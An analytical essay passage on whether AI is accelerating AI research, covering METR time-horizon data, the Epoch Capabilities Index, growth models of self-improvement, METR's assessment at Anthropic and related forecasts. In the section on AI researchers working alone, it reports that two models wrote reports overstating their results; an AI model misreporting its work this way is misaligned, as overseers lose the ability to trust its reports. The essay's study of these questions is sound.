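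Companies train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so the horizon may be growing fastest on the work METR can measure most easily. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam found horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes for the tasks OpenAI's employees give its models and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

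Those estimates are indirect, because Naam used figures converted from a different index of AI ability. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of everyday tasks are impossible for the model because the instructions are unclear or it lacks access to a file, it must complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, that alone makes the horizon almost four times shorter. If 20% were impossible, the model could not exceed 80% however easy the other tasks were. Such failures could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

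If the gap stayed at 33-fold, everyday work would follow the same exponential with a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. It has roughly tripled since June 2026, so the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than METR's. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, but this evidence is the most likely to show a slowdown that METR's chart would miss.

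### Other measures and forecasts

The index Naam converted was the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks by estimating a single ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, much as chess ratings combine games between different opponents. This makes it less dependent on one set of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its points have no direct meaning, whereas people can easily interpret an hour of work.

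In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025), Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. The acceleration therefore also appears outside METR's tasks and began at about the same time. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers.

The index may have sped up again at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

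Whether forecasts have been too high or too low also depends on the measure. Cotra soon found that her January forecast for METR's tasks was too low. But *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that projects a Singularity fairly soon, implies horizons at 80% success more than 100 times as long as those Naam found inside OpenAI and Google. Tasks that no model could complete may explain part of that gap too.

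## Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research

A trend line cannot show whether AI progress will accelerate, because that depends on what drives the trend. AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which is an early and incomplete version of the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, progress could become explosive. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the same loop would produce a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

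### A model of the loop

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and let L be research labour. Economists usually write

dS/dt = c·L^a·S^(1−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a is normally below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate of cL^a/S^b, so each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^b unless labour increases.

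When people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, every doubling of S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b). Growth is therefore hyperbolic if the ratio r = a/b is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1.

Researchers can also estimate the ratio from history. Rearranging the equation shows that S^b is proportional to the accumulated total of L^a. When labour grows exponentially, that total is proportional to cumulative labour raised to the power a. Software efficiency therefore doubles r times each time cumulative labour doubles.

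The table shows the factor by which S grows in three cases, all with a = 0.6 and a starting rate that would double S in a year. In the last column, the supply of computing for experiments is also fixed.

| Year | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.5, fixed computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 15 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 32 | 370 | 20 |
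| 7 | 15 | 128 | 44 million | 52 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,024 | no value | 190 |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and S becomes infinite after 7.2 years. With r at 0.6, each doubling takes 32% longer than the last, but growth never stops, and software still becomes 28 times as efficient in ten years.

The last column matters because researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes chips. Suppose labour and experimental computing are equally important, so that research effort is proportional to √(L × K), where L is labour and K is the computing available for experiments. If K is fixed, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 41%. This halves the effective value of r, from 1.5 to 0.75, which is too low for an explosion. With fixed computing, acceleration would require an original r above 2.

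More efficient software also reduces the computing power that some experiments need, which weakens the limit. But methods that work in small models do not always work in large ones, and tests on the largest models still need a lot of computing power because the models keep growing.

### Estimates of r

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. Their central estimates included about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated an r of 1.2 for AI software, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both sets of estimates include values above and below 1. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy corresponds to an r of about a third, if a is 1.

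The range is wide partly because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two effects, using data from only four AI developers. One version of their analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, meaning that labour could easily replace computing. A second version, which differed only in allowing for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, gave an elasticity of around zero, which would mean that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips.

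Even a precise value of r for the past would not establish whether AI can keep speeding up AI research, because r may fall as the easiest software improvements run out. Growth that begins as hyperbolic can then end as an S-curve.

### Harder ideas and slow steps

David Thorstad's main objection is that a Singularity requires acceleration to continue while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks the claim of such sustained acceleration is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he sees several reasons to expect the opposite.

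One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. Besides the evidence on chips and drugs, he points to farming, where rich countries' research spending rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many cycles of self-improvement.

A reader of *Summary* replied that AI research output can grow faster than the difficulty of research. The model above supports this reply. When r is 1.5, each doubling of software makes a given amount of labour 24% less effective at raising the growth rate. But it also doubles the labour, which raises the growth rate by 52%, so growth ends up about 15% faster. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, and Thorstad's examples show only that returns diminish, which the model already assumes.

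The same reader argued that acceleration is not so extraordinary, since the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run. This argument is less convincing, because that acceleration ended in the twentieth century. Thorstad cites the end of rapid population growth to show how misleading such a trend can be.

Thorstad's second objection concerns bottlenecks. A process cannot run faster than its slowest step allows. If a share p of a research project is work that AI speeds up s times, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

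1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose experiments take a third of a research project's time and AI cannot shorten them. Speeding up everything else tenfold makes the project 2.5 times as fast, a hundredfold speed-up makes it 2.9 times as fast, and no speed-up can make it more than three times as fast. Such a bottleneck limits how much AI can accelerate research, but research would continue at the faster pace. Companies would also have a strong reason to shorten the experiments, for example by running smaller ones.

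Chalmers argued that small gains in ability bring large gains in design, and gave Alan Turing as an example. In his view, Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet he helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence after decades of research.

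### How short a research cycle can get

The philosopher Toby Ord found a different obstacle in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Improvement is continuous in the equation for dS/dt, but AI systems improve in steps. Researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose ability A grows by A² in each generation. Starting from 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after one unit of time, but the stepwise version stays finite after any number of generations. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so a finite-time singularity is impossible however large each improvement is.

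If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Even if each generation adds only the same fixed improvement, the total then reaches infinity within that period. Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the improvements add up to an infinite one.

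Ord thinks generation times are unlikely to approach zero. A successor to today's chip-printing machines can take decades to develop, and a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the model itself stays the same. He therefore considers it plausible that progress will start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, become a much faster exponential once generations cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

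This makes a finite-time singularity less likely but does little to rule out a Singularity in the broader sense. In the example with steps, five generations produced a three-million-fold gain. Ord also points out that AI could make research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, and the world would then get a decade of progress every year.

The efficiency S in these models also differs from intelligence. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher, but the copies may all lack the same skill. But AI that does research can also make its successors smarter. The models leave this out, so Ord treats them as something like a lower bound.

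### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company, but Anthropic has now given METR access to some of its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

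The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
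| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The main estimate uses both public and unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before METR included the most recent internal models. Someone looking only at public models could also have concluded that one model had made a large jump while the underlying pace had hardly changed.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. It is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

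METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which are the figures needed to estimate r. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

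METR also had doubts about Anthropic's own account of the risks. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have made the same one-time change in training methods a year later. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, nostalgebraist argues, the industry's leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024.

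This explanation fits the public data well and agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start. It also shows that a company's progress can double in speed and stay fast for a year or more with little help from AI agents, since those of 2024 were too weak to provide much. Most of METR's evidence that AI now sustains the faster pace is redacted. Because METR saw that evidence, its conclusion is probably the better guide to Anthropic, but it is a small team's judgement and the public cannot repeat the analysis.

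### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and AI has so far sped up only algorithmic progress. If better algorithms normally provide a share s of the growth in effective compute, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double that growth rate. A share between a half and two-thirds gives a factor between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's figures. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth of about 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold to 6-fold from better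 algorithms, which gives a factor between about 3.2 and 2.7. Cotra then widens her range to between 2 and 3, because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

The second step assumes that labour and experimental computing are equally important, as in the last column of the first table. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

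Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra estimates that after several months of acceleration it would take perhaps ten times as much. She compares this to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many staff would achieve less, because large teams have to coordinate and often duplicate work.

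All this also assumes that points on the capability index are proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. If they are not, twice as many points a year may not mean twice the growth in effective compute. The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table repeats the first two steps, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms provide half of normal growth.

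| Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

The answer also depends on labour's share of research effort. In the middle row, it falls to about 4 if that share is two-thirds and rises to about 15 if it is a third. Tenfold labour is a reasonable central estimate, but the available evidence is consistent with anything from about twofold to well over tenfold.

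Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a fourfold claim, including over what people had been asked and how long they had spent answering. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were far worse than the ones Anthropic's staff use now, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

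Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step shows why this might not happen. In the model, each doubling of software efficiency requires 1/r doublings of labour to keep the growth rate constant. The extra labour from AI therefore has to keep growing quickly to hold the new pace, and even faster to raise it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke the loop into three stages to see what METR's findings imply for each.

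| Stage | His update |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of computing could still limit it |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | Slightly stronger |

The first stage changes the threshold for an explosion, because labour can grow faster than software efficiency if better AI is also smarter. If labour doubles m times each time efficiency doubles, growth accelerates when m × r is above 1. If computing is fixed and counts for half of research effort, m × r has to be above 2. At Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 for r, m would then have to be above about 1.7.

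On the second stage, Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still start to matter later. In the earlier example, where experiments take a third of the time, ten times the labour gives a 2.5-fold speed-up, almost as much as the 3.2-fold speed-up under Cotra's square-root rule. With a hundred times the labour, the speed-up is 2.9-fold in the example and tenfold under Cotra's rule. The effect of the first tenfold increase is therefore little help in telling which rule applies.

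Davidson now expects companies to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but he is still unsure whether an explosion will follow. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### What AI researchers can do alone

Tests in which AI does the research by itself have given much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Each ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already seen the human method, so their results are not a fair test of invention.

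Kirgis and colleagues tried a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These tests do not contradict METR, because an AI that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors can make a research team much faster even if people choose the questions and judge the answers. But the tests are evidence against treating today's speed-up as the beginning of fully automated research. If people still have to provide the ideas and the judgement, those steps become the slow part of every project, and the formula for bottlenecks applies to them as much as to experiments.

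Three research problems are a small sample, and one was tested on models that companies had already replaced. The tests also do not show how quickly AI is improving at this kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Three futures that look alike for a year

Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points a year after the acceleration, compared with about 15 before. Three different processes could produce that first year. A one-time improvement in training, spread over several models, might have added about 14 points, after which the index would return to its old pace. The faster pace might continue. Or the pace might keep rising towards a finite-time singularity, which the last column of the table below places in October 2028. The table shows the points that would be gained from October 2025 in each case,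 assuming the index rises with the logarithm of software efficiency.

| Date | One-time gain | Lasting faster pace | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| April 2027 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 50 |
| October 2027 | 44 | 58 | 79 |

The three columns differ by at most 1.5 points in the first year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an uncertainty range of about seven points for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, so nobody could have told the columns apart by October 2026. They differ by six to seven points by April 2027, and the difference should be obvious by October 2027 if the index is still reliable.

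METR's analysis rejects a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller lasting acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well.

Past growth is also a poor guide to what happens once AI takes over AI research. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models growth as exponential while people design AI and hyperbolic once AI is good enough to design itself. If intelligence is measured by processor speed, speed doubles every 18 months, and computers start a hundred times below the brain, the exponential phase lasts ten years and the hyperbolic phase about two. The resulting date is unreliable because processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence. But Kendiukhov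 is right mathematically that the same exponential record could come before any later pattern of growth. If AI takes over the research gradually, some acceleration should appear before it reaches human level.

Even if AI can keep speeding up AI research, acceleration alone would not prove that progress will become infinite in a finite time. In Ord's example, an ability whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on never reaches infinity.

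Other measurements could distinguish between these explanations sooner than the index. If AI assistance is the cause, other companies should speed up as their own models reach the level of Anthropic's. If Anthropic adopted reasoning training late, OpenAI has already sped up and should not do so again. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers slightly favours the second explanation, though it may also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

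Companies could also run controlled experiments in which similar research teams get the same computing budget but AI models of different ability, then compare the algorithmic improvements each team finds. This would show how much AI labour adds when computing is fixed. Varying the computing budget while keeping the models the same would show how soon a shortage of chips matters. Without such experiments, estimates of r have to rely on historical data from a period when labour and computing grew together.

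Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for training large models. If those times keep falling along with the cost of each improvement, the case for continued acceleration becomes stronger. If they settle at a few months, the acceleration will probably end, leaving exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

The choice of ability measure can also mislead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that equal steps on the Epoch index may not be equal gains in ability, and that the acceleration of 2024 could partly be an artefact that the index shares with METR's time horizons. Ord adds that a time horizon could become infinite without anything explosive happening. A model would reach that point if it never failed at the tested kind of task, but it might still be poor at other kinds of work.

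The pace of research also depends on decisions that none of these models include. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow the improvement of its AI models so that safety measures could catch up. If companies did so, the index would rise more slowly, and a researcher who saw only the scores could easily mistake the slowdown for diminishing returns.
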